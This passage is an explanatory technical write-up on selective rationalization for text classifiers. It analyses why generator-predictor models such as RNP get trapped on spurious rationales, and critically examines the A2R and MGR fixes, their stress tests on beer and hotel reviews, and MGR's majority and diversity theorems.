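Codes produce the same hill in the loss. In the earlier example with commas and full stops, one policy selects the full stop in positive reviews and the comma in negative ones, and another does the reverse. When the two are mixed equally, the selected mark carries no information about the label, and the loss is at its peak. The loss falls to zero as either policy takes over. Both policies give rationales that are useless to a reader, but any slight imbalance at the start pushes training towards one of them.

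Concavity alone does not guarantee a trap, because a straight line is also concave. If one predictor could handle both sentences as well as two specialists, the loss in the example would be 2 − p, which falls steadily from 2 to 1. The payoff table excludes this case by making the predictor specialize in one sentence. A real network may well be able to learn both, but only if it sees enough of each, and a generator that nearly always selects X₂ provides few examples of X₁. The paper identifies the predictor's overfitting as the fundamental cause of the concavity.

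### Two stress tests

The researchers tested whether real networks get stuck in this way by setting traps in BeerAdvocate reviews. The generator selected one sentence per review, as in the theory. The target was the aroma or palate rating, and the trap was the first sentence, which usually describes the beer's appearance. Annotators marked the first sentence as relevant to aroma in only 0.5% of the test reviews and to palate in 0.2%.

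In the first test, Beer-Skewed, the researchers gave the predictor a bad start by training it on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then added an untrained generator and trained the two together as usual. Later papers adopted this skewed pre-training as a standard test.

The second, Beer-Biased, changes the data instead. The researchers put a comma or a full stop at the beginning of each training review, using one mark for positive and the other for negative. The mark matched the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of reviews and did not match in the rest. It is an easy clue, but it predicts the label less accurately than the right sentence does.

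The table shows rationale F1 and the percentage of test reviews in which the generator selected the first sentence. It includes A2R, the paper's proposed fix, which adds a second predictor.

| Aspect and setting | RNP: F1 | RNP: first sentence | A2R: F1 | A2R: first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, skewed 10 epochs | 61.5 | 14.5 | 69.2 | 10.4 |
| Aroma, skewed 15 epochs | 49.3 | 31.2 | 51.7 | 35.7 |
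| Aroma, skewed 20 epochs | 11.0 | 80.5 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Palate, skewed 10 epochs | 5.5 | 63.9 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| Palate, skewed 15 epochs | 1.3 | 83.1 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
| Palate, skewed 20 epochs | 0.6 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 97.0 |
| Aroma, mark matches 70% | 63.4 | 12.6 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| Aroma, mark matches 75% | 52.3 | 25.3 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| Aroma, mark matches 80% | 3.4 | 99.9 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| Palate, mark matches 70% | 47.3 | 24.3 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
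| Palate, mark matches 75% | 0.6 | 100.0 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
| Palate, mark matches 80% | 0.6 | 100.0 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

After 20 epochs of skewed pre-training on palate, RNP selected the first sentence in every test review and scored an F1 of 0.6. Its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 83.8% for an RNP model trained normally on the same aspect, so it had reached a worse solution even judged by prediction accuracy, as the theory predicts. After 10 epochs of skewed pre-training, it selected the first sentence in only 63.9% of reviews, but its F1 was still only 5.5, so most of its other selections must have been wrong too.

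RNP fails abruptly in the biased test. On palate, its F1 drops from 47.3 to 0.6 when the share of reviews in which the mark matches the label rises from 70% to 75%. A hill between good and bad solutions would produce this pattern, because a small change in the starting conditions could send the generator and predictor down the other side. The paper reports one figure for each setting and no spread across runs, so chance may explain part of the drop.

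It's less clear what the trapped predictor was using, but it seems to have relied mainly on the opinion about appearance, which correlates with the palate rating. The test reviews behind these figures had no added marks, yet RNP still reached 80.0% accuracy in the 75% palate setting, and adding marks to the test reviews only changed this to 79.8%. The mark may have mattered most early in training, by drawing the generator to the sentence about appearance.

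A generator can also start from a bad initialization. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) pre-trained the generator to select the first word of a review if the label was positive and leave it out if the label was negative, then paired it with an untrained predictor. The experiment stopped pre-training at different points, according to how often the selection or omission of the first word matched the label. When it matched in 63.1% of cases, RNP later reached an F1 of 43.9 on palate. At 75.5%, its F1 was only 8.8, but its accuracy was 87.6%, just 2.4 points below that of a normally trained RNP model. The skewed predictor had lowered RNP's accuracy by about eight points, so a developer who monitored accuracy could more easily have missed this positional code.

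### A2R: a second predictor that reads everything

A2R, short for "attention-to-rationale", gives the generator feedback on sentences that it does not select. The generator assigns each sentence a weight, and the weights sum to 1. As in RNP, the weights determine which sentence the ordinary predictor receives. They also serve as soft attention for a second predictor, which receives the whole review with each sentence scaled by its weight. If X₁ has a weight of 0.1 and X₂ a weight of 0.9, the second predictor still receives some of X₁ and can learn from it.

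The two predictors have separate losses, L_r for the ordinary one and L_a for the one with attention. A third term, JS, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are:

- The ordinary predictor minimises L_r + λ·JS.
- The generator and the attention predictor minimise L_a + λ·JS.

The ordinary predictor's own loss sends no gradient to the generator. After training, A2R discards the attention predictor, so unselected text still cannot affect the final prediction.

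Attention is used because its loss can be convex, meaning that a blend of policies has at most the average of their losses. RNP averages the losses of separate selections, whereas attention averages the inputs before the predictor reads them. Suppose that the predictor has unlimited capacity and that no two word vectors point in the same direction, so that it can recognise a word however small its weight. A blend of two sets of weights then gives the predictor at least as much information as either set alone, and the loss cannot rise to a peak between them. The paper also proves a more general version, though by its own account the conditions may be impossible to verify in practice.

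Convexity removes the trap but does not lead the generator to the right sentence. Under the same assumptions, the predictor can recover the full review from any weights above zero, so all such weights have the same loss. In the paper's illustration, the attention loss is lowest where the worse sentence gets more weight. The JS term is meant to correct this. When λ is zero, the generator is trained on the attention loss alone, and a larger λ moves its loss towards that of hard selection. The researchers argue from a sketch of the curves that an intermediate λ combines the advantages of both, but they don't prove it.

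Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, provide independent evidence for the two loss curve shapes. Their inputs were mosaics of five images, only one of which determined the label. They fixed the weight on that image, trained a classifier, and measured how much a slightly higher weight would reduce the loss. With hard selection, the benefit was small at low weights and grew as the weight rose, which matches a concave curve that gets steeper on the way down. With soft attention, the benefit shrank towards zero as the weight rose, which matches a convex curve that flattens out.

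The theoretical analysis also shows that a concave loss can simply slow training. In a simplified linear model, hard selection eventually found the right part of the mosaic. The other parts, unlike the sentence about appearance, contained no information that the classifier could use to predict the label.

A2R worked in most of the stress-test runs in which RNP failed. In the 75% palate setting, its F1 was 47.9, compared with 0.6 for RNP. On ordinary beer reviews, it raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance. The researchers link this pattern to interlocking. When they trained RNP on aroma or palate, it selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of cases during the first seven epochs. They saw nothing comparable for appearance. But the overall verdict is a strong spurious clue to the other ratings, so a model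 might select it early even without interlocking.

A2R failed in the hardest skewed setting. After 20 epochs of pre-training on palate, it selected the first sentence in 97.0% of reviews and scored 0.6 F1, the same as RNP. The researchers then set λ to zero, so the generator trained only on the attention loss. In theory this system cannot interlock, but it still selected the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews and scored 2.2 F1. They concluded that the cause might be gradient saturation in the predictor rather than interlocking.

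Saturation means that a network has become so confident that it barely learns any more. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the predictor's score is the predicted probability minus the label (0 or 1). For a positive review, a predictor at 0.5 has a gradient of −0.5, and one at 0.99 has a gradient of only −0.01. Twenty epochs on the same sentences could well produce such confidence, but the researchers did not test this directly. The two predictors also share the recurrent network that reads the text, so the skewed pre-training presumably affected the attention predictor too, which may have contributed to the problem. Liu and colleagues' FR, which has one generator and no attention predictor, later reached 52.9 in this setting, so recovery from this starting point is possible.

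### What the theory leaves out

The concavity theorem assumes that the predictor immediately finds its best response to each version of the generator. Real networks learn in small steps, and their relative speed can change the result. Suppose that in the payoff game the generator selects each sentence half the time and the predictor plays each strategy half the time. If the predictor moves first, it will fit X₂, because that gives a loss of 6 instead of 10.5, and the pair ends at the worse equilibrium. If the generator moves first, it will select X₁, because that gives a loss of 5.5 instead of 11, and the pair ends at the better equilibrium. Other payoffs could reverse these outcomes, but the example shows that the shape of L\* alone does not determine where training ends.

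Liu and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they trained RNP with 25 combinations of learning rates, which set the size of each network's steps. With the generator's rate at 0.0005, F1 was 72.9 when the predictor's rate was 0.0001, 55.7 when it was 0.0005, and 50.5 when it was 0.001. A slow predictor gave the best results, by a margin larger than any of A2R's gains on ordinary beer reviews.

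Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that the predictor tends to be ahead because its predictions change smoothly at every step, while the generator's hard mask may stay the same over many steps as the predictor keeps fitting it. They argue that soft attention and similar additions make interlocking less likely but do not eliminate it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) likewise attributes interlocking to one network adapting too quickly to the other's noisy early output. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization*, instead attribute it to the generator no longer exploring new selections.

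If the attention loss is safe and the hard loss is not, it should help to start with attention and bring in hard selection later. The A2R experiments tested this by raising λ from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs, and the results were slightly worse in almost every setting. On Vashisht and Ramaswamy's five-image mosaics, however, training with soft attention first and hard selection afterwards raised the share of cases where both the focus and the label were confident and correct to 59.0%, from about 37% with either method alone. The two systems differ in many ways, so it's hard to say why the order helped in only one.

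The theorem also assumes that the generator selects exactly one sentence. Most RNP models instead select words, each with its own probability, so the first step of the proof no longer holds. For example, one policy might always select only "excellent" from the hotel review, and another only "location". Averaging their probabilities gives each word a probability of one half. If the generator draws the words independently, it will select both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, which the original policies never do. The loss of this blend is not an average of the two original losses, and it could be lower if the words are much more informative together. Concavity still holds for probabilities assigned to whole masks, but a generator that decides word by word cannot produce every such distribution.

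A2R's advantage is less consistent with word-level selection. In the original paper it did well on film reviews, where it selected words and raised F1 from 24.1 to 34.9. But when Liu and colleagues reimplemented it to select words, on decorrelated beer reviews and on hotel reviews, the results were mixed:

| Aspect | RNP: F1 | A2R: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| Beer: aroma | 58.1 | 63.2 |
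| Beer: palate | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| Hotel: location | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| Hotel: service | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 31.6 | 33.3 |

A2R was now 8.1 points behind RNP on palate, the aspect where it had gained the most with whole sentences. Both the data and the unit of selection had changed, and decorrelated reviews contain fewer sentences about the wrong aspect that could mislead the generator. Liu and colleagues were also testing a rival to their own method, though they report tuning all the baselines extensively.

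## How are several generators trained with one predictor?

MGR, which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, trains several generators with one predictor, whereas A2R keeps one generator and adds a second predictor. Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor learns badly because it receives only the part of each text that a single generator selects. If that generator selects poorly early in training, the predictor has only those poor selections to learn from.

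A review in Liu and colleagues' paper on asymmetric learning rates shows how little of the text a predictor can receive. The reviewer complains about a smell of stale cereal grains and rates the aroma negatively. RNP selects only a hyphen from the review and predicts "negative". A predictor trained on such rationales cannot learn that "stale" indicates a negative rating, because the rationales leave the word out.

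With several generators, the predictor receives several selections from the same text. One generator may pick the hyphen while another picks "stale cereal grains", and the predictor trains on both. Liu and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about the limit of infinitely many generators, but they use three as a compromise between performance and training time.

### One training step

Take the hotel review from the beginning, with its "excellent location" and "terrific" breakfast buffet, and suppose that three untrained generators each select a rationale from it. The predictor classifies each rationale separately. The correct label for the location is positive, and the probabilities here are invented:

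| Generator | Rationale | Probability of "positive" | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "excellent location" | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | "breakfast buffet" | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 3 | "!" | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The prediction loss for this review is the average of the three cross-entropies, about 0.44. Each mask also incurs the usual penalties for length and scattered selections. With Zᵢ for the rationale of generator i and Mᵢ for its mask, the full loss for one text is

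L = (1/n) · Σᵢ [H(Y, f_P(Zᵢ)) + Ω(Mᵢ)]

This formula divides the penalties by n as well, so each generator has the same balance between prediction and penalties as in RNP. With n = 1, the formula is the RNP loss.

The predictor never receives the three rationales combined. A combined rationale could be three times as long as the limit allows. The predictor could then use the good part and ignore the rest, which would hide the third generator's poor choice.

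The generators affect one another only through the predictor. The gradient for generator 3 passes only through its own mask, so its update depends on how well the predictor classified "!" and not on what the other two generators selected. But if generator 1 keeps selecting sentences about location, the predictor gets better at classifying them, and generator 3 then gets a lower loss whenever it happens to select one. RNP has only one generator, so if it gets stuck on poor sentences, no other generator can improve the predictor in this way.

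In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

```
create generators G[1..n] with different random weights
create one predictor P
learning rates: i·η for G[i], η/n for P

for each batch of texts X with labels Y:
    L = 0
    for i = 1 to n:
        M = sample a 0/1 mask from G[i](X)
        Z = M ⊙ X
        L = L + cross_entropy(P(Z), Y) + Ω(M)
    L = L / n
    compute the gradients of L
    update every generator and P once, each at its own rate

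stop early, according to accuracy on the validation set
keep G[1] and P, discard G[2..n]
```

The sampling step is the same as in RNP. To get gradients through it, an implementer can use the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, as *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) does for a model with one generator. This combines two techniques described earlier. The predictor receives exact zeros and ones, but the gradient calculation uses the smooth Gumbel-softmax values instead.

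Liu and colleagues build their networks with 200-dimensional GRUs (gated recurrent units, a common kind of recurrent network). The inputs are 100-dimensional GloVe vectors, which are word vectors pretrained on a large body of text. They cut texts off at 256 tokens and train on a single graphics card.

### Learning rates: different early, alike late

The generators should disagree at the start of training, since three copies of the same generator would give the predictor no more information than one. They should agree by the end, so that a user can rely on any one of them. A penalty on similar rationales would help early in training but hurt at the end, because it would keep pushing the generators apart even after they had all found the right sentence.

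MGR instead relies on different initial weights and different learning rates. After finding a suitable rate η, Liu and colleagues train generator i at i·η and the predictor at η/n. With η = 0.0003 and three generators, the generators' rates are 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0009, and the predictor's rate is 0.0001. The update for generator i is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − i·η · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to that generator's parameters. Even if two generators had the same weights and the same gradient, they would be in different places after one step. But when the gradient is zero, the step is zero at any rate. The rates therefore change the paths that the generators take through training without changing which solutions minimise the loss.

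The factor 1/n in the loss barely slows training down, because Liu and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. This division cancels out a constant factor, so the size of the steps has to be set through the learning rates.

The predictor's low learning rate makes MGR's results harder to interpret. With three generators, the predictor learns at a third of the rate of the slowest generator and a ninth of the rate of the fastest. Liu and colleagues found in their work on asymmetric rates that slowing the predictor helps even with only one generator, so part of MGR's benefit may come from the slower predictor rather than the number of generators.

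The learning rates also become harder to set as n grows, as Liu and colleagues warn. With nine generators, the fastest would have a learning rate nine times that of the slowest and 81 times that of the predictor, so it is hard to find an η that suits them all.

### Why one generator is enough after training

After training, MGR keeps only the first generator and the predictor. The first generator also learns the slowest, but this should not matter if all the generators end up selecting the same words.

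Liu and colleagues checked this in two ways on decorrelated beer reviews. First, they compared the first generator's F1 with the average for all three generators. The scores were 83.7 against 84.1 for appearance, 76.5 in both cases for aroma, and 66.6 against 66.9 for palate. Keeping only one generator therefore barely changes F1, but this doesn't prove that the generators select the same rationales, since they could make different mistakes equally often.

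The second check compares the masks directly. For generators i and j, the share of selected tokens on which they differ is

D = ‖Mᵢ − Mⱼ‖₁ / (‖Mᵢ‖₁ + ‖Mⱼ‖₁)

D is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks with no token in common. If two generators each select 20 tokens and share 16, each has 4 that the other lacks, so D = 8/40 = 0.2. Two generators that each selected a random 15% of a long text would have a D of about 0.85.

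Liu and colleagues plotted D over 1,000 training steps for every pair of generators and all three aspects. D starts high and gradually falls in every case, with values ranging from about 0.9 down to about 0.1 for appearance and aroma, and down to about 0.2 for palate. The generators therefore start out about as different as random selection would make them and end up close but not identical. This agreement is not evidence that the rationales are good, because three generators that had all settled on the same punctuation code would also have a D near zero.

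We can expect the generators to agree because, for any given state of the predictor, they are all trained to select the words in each text that give the lowest sum of cross-entropy and penalties. If one selection is clearly best, they should all move towards it. But if two phrases serve equally well, like the spotless room and the clean bathroom, the loss would not make the generators choose the same one.

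To support their claim that the generators converge, Liu and colleagues also cite *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). Reordering a neural network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. *Git Re-Basin* takes two image classifiers trained separately from different starting weights, reorders the units of one to match the other, and then blends their weights in varying proportions. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the blends had no higher loss than the originals.

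This result concerns only loss. It does not show that the two networks give the same outputs, since two classifiers can have the same loss and be wrong about different pictures. Ainsworth and colleagues also construct a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect in this way, and conclude that the property comes from how networks are trained and not from their architecture. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), the original demonstrations used only networks with layer normalisation (a rescaling of the signals inside the network) that were 16 or 32 times wider than usual, although later work removed the need for layer normalisation. None of this transfers easily to small recurrent networks that select words. The measurements of D are much better evidence for keeping one generator, but they cover only the decorrelated beer data.

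### How MGR differs from an ensemble

Training several models and combining their outputs is an old technique called ensembling. In a typical ensemble, each model trains separately, often on a different sample of the data, and every model runs on each new input. The ensemble then averages their predictions or puts them to a vote.

An ensemble of three RNP models would have three generators and three predictors. If one pair became interlocked, the other two could not correct it, because its predictor would still train only on its own generator's rationales. The user would also get three rationales for each prediction, and the averaged label would depend on all of them. One could keep only the most accurate model, but accuracy does not reliably indicate the quality of rationales, as the introspective generator showed.

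MGR trains all its generators on the same data with the same predictor, and the differences between the generators matter only during training. A new text passes through one generator and one predictor, so the user gets one rationale and, as in RNP, unselected words cannot affect the predictor.

The extra cost therefore falls on training. Counting each generator or predictor as one module of roughly equal size gives:

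| Method | Modules in training | Modules in use |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 2 | 2 |
| A2R | 3 | 2 |
| MGR with three generators | 4 | 2 |
| Ensemble of three RNP models | 6 | 6 |

The figure for A2R treats its two predictors as separate networks, although in the original version they share the recurrent part.

Ruggeri and Signorelli measured parameters and training time when they built their own version of MGR to compare with their genetic method. On HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled for hate speech, their MGR had 17,032 trainable parameters, or 4,258 per module. FR, whose generator and predictor share one encoder, had 4,324. MGR had nearly four times as many parameters but took only about a third longer to train, at 3.34 minutes per run compared with 2.52 for FR. The ratio could be quite different for long reviews, because the networks were tiny, the posts had at most 30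 tokens, and training time also depends on when early stopping ends a run. Their version also kept only the first generator for testing. They list a single learning rate of 0.001, so it may not have included the separate rates that Liu and colleagues use to keep the generators different from one another.

### A cheaper variant with a shared encoder

Most of a module's parameters are in its encoder, the recurrent network that turns each word and its context into a vector. A generator also has a head, a small linear layer that turns each vector into a selection score. Liu and colleagues tried a version in which all three generators share one encoder and each has its own head. For networks of the size that Ruggeri and Signorelli used, this would reduce the total from 17,032 parameters to roughly 8,600, barely more than RNP has with separate encoders.

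Sharing an encoder reduces variety among the generators, because the three heads all work from the same word vectors and the encoder can have only one learning rate. On the original beer reviews, with about 20% of the text selected, sharing lowered F1 by less than a point for appearance and aroma, but from 57.3 to 49.9 for palate. With about 10% selected, F1 for appearance fell from 65.0 to 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that a 10% limit is too tight for an aspect where annotators marked over 18% of the text, and that the shared encoder worsened the problem by limiting how widely the generators could explore. The full version reached 65.0 under the same limit, so most of the drop must come from the sharing, at least in that run.

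## Why should several generators help, and does the argument hold?

Liu and colleagues offer a separate theoretical argument for how multiple generators counter each of RNP's two failures. They argue that spurious correlation is reduced because most generators probably start on the right text and the predictor follows the majority. They also argue that several generators produce more varied rationales, which counters degeneration by making the predictor less likely to overfit to one meaningless pattern.

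### The majority argument

The model reuses the two-player game behind interlocking. X₁ is text about the target aspect, and X₂ is text about another aspect that correlates with it. Each generator starts on one or the other. A number α between 0 and 1 describes the predictor, which fits only X₁ at α = 1 and only X₂ at α = 0. The payoff is a when the predictor fits what a generator selects and b when it fits the other text, with a greater than b. In between, the payoff is a weighted average. If k of the n generators start on X₁, the predictor's total payoff is

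R(α) = k·[αa + (1−α)b] + (n−k)·[(1−α)a + αb]

and its slope is

dR/dα = (a − b)(2k − n)

Because a − b is positive, the sign of the slope depends only on whether k is more than half of n. With a = −1 and b = −10, the slope is 9 when two of three generators are right, so the predictor improves its payoff by moving towards X₁. When only one is right, the slope is −9 and the predictor moves towards X₂.

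Liu and colleagues then assume that each generator independently starts on the right text with probability Pc. The number k follows a binomial distribution, and for odd n the probability of a wrong majority is

P(wrong) = Σ C(n,k) · Pcᵏ · (1−Pc)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to (n−1)/2

Their estimate of Pc is 0.67. For three generators, the chance that all start on the wrong text is 0.33³, or 0.04, and the chance that exactly one starts on the right text is 3 · 0.67 · 0.33², or 0.22. Together that makes about 0.25. The paper gives the formula but no worked values, which come out as follows:

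| Generators | Wrong majority, Pc = 0.67 | Wrong majority, Pc = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if Pc exceeds 0.5, enough generators will bring this probability below any chosen level. The proof uses the law of large numbers. As n grows, the share of generators that are right approaches Pc, which is more than half. But the improvement is slow. At Pc = 0.67, reducing the probability to 5% takes about 20 generators, and under MGR's learning-rate schedule the fastest of 20 would learn 400 times as fast as the predictor.

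The last column shows that the argument reverses when Pc is below 0.5. Adding two generators to one changes the majority only if both new generators disagree with the first. At Pc = 0.67, they correct a wrong first generator with probability 0.33 · 0.67² = 0.148 and overrule a right one with probability 0.67 · 0.33² = 0.073, a net gain of 0.075. At Pc = 0.4, the two probabilities are 0.096 and 0.144, a net loss of 0.048.

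### Condorcet's jury theorem

This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the jury grows. In MGR, the generators correspond to the jurors, their starting texts to the votes, and the predictor's gradient to the vote count.

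The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the conclusion about certainty untenable for realistic juries. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and a misleading witness makes them all more likely to be wrong. MGR's generators have different random weights, but they share an architecture, word vectors and training data. If any of these shared elements makes the wrong text easier to select, it does so for every generator.

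Suppose instead that the shared conditions are favourable in three quarters of cases and misleading in the rest. Each generator starts on the right text with probability 0.84 in the favourable cases and 0.16 in the misleading ones. The average is still 0.67, but the risk of a wrong majority is now 0.28 with three generators. Adding more generators never brings the risk below 0.25, because it makes a wrong majority more likely in the misleading cases.

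### Is the right text more likely at the start?

Liu and colleagues estimate Pc from the aroma data. They count only negative reviews because they balance the classes by the number of negative reviews during training. Of the 30,564 negative reviews, they treat the 15,169 in the decorrelated subset as containing only X₁ and the other 15,395 as containing both X₁ and X₂. That gives 30,564 pieces of right text and 15,395 pieces of wrong text, so Pc = 30,564/45,959 = 0.665.

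This method can't produce a value below 0.5 for any dataset. It assumes that every review contains X₁ and only some contain X₂, so X₁ can never be the rarer of the two. The estimate therefore can't test that assumption.

Estimating Pc by counting words instead puts it below 0.5. Reviews in the decorrelated subset still discuss appearance and taste, though the ratings agree less. An untrained generator has no information about which sentences predict the label, so its chance of selecting text about aroma should depend on how much of the review is about aroma. Annotators marked 15.6% of the text for aroma and 18.5% for appearance. Between these two aspects, a random word is about aroma only 46% of the time, and three generators would do slightly worse than one. This estimate is also crude, because a review has several other aspects, which would split the wrong votes.

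Neither count measures how easily training finds each kind of text. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial datasets with two features and varied both properties. In one setting, the first feature indicated the label 90% of the time, while the second did so 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on the second feature more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias increased with depth. Linear models showed little of it. The effect also appeared in images of a circle and a square, where a standard image classifier relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable clue.

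Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give frequency a larger role. They show mathematically that linear networks learn a feature faster when it belongs to a larger cluster of the training data, which gives some support to counting reviews. In their experiments on images, however, the misleading features again had lower predictivity and higher availability than the right ones. In one dataset of bird photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a network can classify most of them from the background.

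None of these experiments involved text or generators, but they suggest that most generators could select X₂ early in training even if X₁ is more common and more informative. For example, beer reviews usually open with the appearance, which may make sentences about appearance easier to find than sentences about aroma.

### Does a generator start on one kind of text?

The binomial model also assumes that each generator consistently selects either X₁ or X₂ across the whole dataset. An untrained generator is more likely to select a mixture of text. Suppose every generator selects X₁ in 67% of reviews and X₂ in the rest. The predictor then receives X₁ 67% of the time, whether there is one generator or nine. Under the paper's majority rule, even RNP would move towards the right text. Extra generators help only to the extent that each has already developed its own preference.

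There is a more general reason to expect little from simply adding generators. MGR's prediction loss, averaged over its n generators, equals the expected loss of a single generator that picks one of the n at random for each review and uses its mask. MGR and RNP therefore have the same kind of objective for prediction loss, and any benefit must come from how training proceeds.

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, derived a result of this kind for a game in which a sender network describes an object in invented symbols and a receiver network has to identify it. A receiver trained with several senders learns to interpret the mixture of their messages, and the objective has the same form for any number of senders. Michel and colleagues suggest that this may explain why larger populations brought so little benefit in earlier experiments.

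### Unequal payoffs

In the paper's symmetric payoff table, a predictor loses the same amount, a − b, by misfitting a generator on X₁ as by misfitting one on X₂. The table that inspired it, from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, is asymmetric. Its payoffs are −1 and −10 for X₁ and −2 and −20 for X₂, so a mismatch lowers the payoff by 9 on X₁ and by 18 on X₂.

With two right generators out of three, the totals are:

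- Predictor fits X₁: 2·(−1) + 1·(−20) = −22
- Predictor fits X₂: 2·(−10) + 1·(−2) = −22

The two-to-one majority produces only a tie, because a generator on the wrong text influences the predictor twice as strongly as one on the right text. In general, more than two thirds of the generators must be right, the same threshold that a single generator's selections have to pass. With three generators, all three must therefore start on the right text, which happens with probability 0.67³, or about 0.30, compared with 0.67 for a single generator. Given this imbalance, three generators are less likely than one to push the predictor the right way.

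More generators would not make the argument hold here. The unrounded estimate of Pc is 0.665, just under two thirds, so with infinitely many generators the predictor would always move towards the wrong text. These payoffs are invented, and others would help MGR, but they show that a majority of generators is not enough in general. The outcome depends on the number of generators on each side multiplied by how much the predictor stands to lose on that side.

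### What happens after the first step

Theorem 1 equates the direction of the predictor's first step with the outcome of training. But the generators also change, in response to the predictor's current state, not the direction it is moving. In the symmetric game, a generator gets a higher payoff from X₁ when α is above 0.5 and from X₂ when it is below.

Suppose a = −1, b = −11, the predictor starts at α = 0.2, and two of three generators select the right text, X₁. The predictor's gradient then points towards X₁. But a generator that selects X₁ scores 0.2·(−1) + 0.8·(−11) = −9, while one that selects X₂ scores 0.8·(−1) + 0.2·(−11) = −3, so either of the two generators on X₁ would score higher by switching. If one switches before α passes 0.5, most generators select X₂ and the predictor's gradient points back towards X₂.

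As in RNP, the result therefore depends on which networks learn faster, and in MGR the predictor is the slowest. This should matter less when training starts from scratch, because an untrained predictor fits neither text and does little to change what the generators select. The majority then has time to influence the predictor, and once α is above 0.5, the same mechanism draws the remaining generators to X₁. After skewed pre-training, by contrast, the predictor already fits the wrong text.

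The model also looks too pessimistic about MGR in practice. If a wrong majority always led to a wrong result, about a quarter of runs with three generators would fail. Liu and colleagues ran MGR on aroma with five random seeds at each of three rationale lengths, and the standard deviation of F1 was at most 1.1 points, so it seems that no run ended on the wrong text. If each run independently had a one in four chance of failing, all fifteen would succeed only about 1% of the time. Runs with the same seed may not be independent, but the result suggests that something other than the initial majority determines which text MGR selects.

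### The diversity argument

The argument against degeneration uses entropy, which measures how varied a random quantity is. A generator that selects a comma or a full stop with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. Liu and colleagues define the diversity of MGR as the joint entropy of all its rationales, H(Z₁, …, Zₙ), and their Theorem 2 states that

H(Zᵢ) ≤ H(Z₁, …, Zₙ) ≤ H(Z₁) + … + H(Zₙ)

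For two generators, the left side follows from H(Z₁, Z₂) = H(Z₁) + H(Z₂|Z₁), since the last term cannot be negative. The right side follows because the mutual information, H(Z₁) + H(Z₂) − H(Z₁, Z₂), cannot be negative. Induction extends both to any number of generators. Three independent generators that each choose between a comma and a full stop with equal probability have a joint entropy of 3 bits, while three that always make the same choice have 1 bit. The paper concludes that several generators are never less diverse than one, and that this alleviates degeneration.

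The inequality is correct, and its left side becomes an equality when each rationale determines the others. The paper wrongly says that this happens only if all the rationales are the same. If one generator selects a comma exactly when another selects a full stop, their rationales always differ, yet the joint entropy is still 1 bit.

A larger problem is that the predictor classifies the rationales one at a time, with no indication of which generator each came from. The relevant quantity is therefore the entropy of the mixture, meaning of a rationale from a randomly chosen generator. The two measures can differ in either direction:

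| Three generators | Joint entropy | Entropy of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently selects a comma or a full stop at random | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| One always selects a comma, one a full stop, one a hyphen | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

In the top row, diversity as the paper defines it has tripled, but the predictor trains on the same mix of commas and full stops as it would with one generator. In the bottom row, the joint entropy is zero, although the predictor receives three different marks. The theorem's guarantee also does not apply to the mixture. If one generator selects a comma or a full stop at random and the other two always select a comma, the mixture has an entropy of 0.65 bits, less than the 1 bit the first generator has alone.

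Even real variety doesn't rule out degeneration. In Liu and colleagues' later experiment, a predictor could fit very varied random fragments in training. Several generators could also use different but compatible codes. One might signal the label with a comma or a full stop, another with a hyphen or an exclamation mark, and a third with two colour words. A predictor with enough capacity could learn all three and reach zero loss.

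Michel and colleagues observed this kind of coexistence in their communication game. They arranged 20 sender-receiver pairs in a ring and trained each with its neighbours. On photographs, receivers identified the right object 97.1% of the time from the messages of senders they had trained with. But those senders' messages had a similarity of only 0.28, where 1 means identical. The receivers had learned several codes at once, and nothing in training required the senders to agree on one. The receivers' accuracy was 5.4% with senders they had not trained with.

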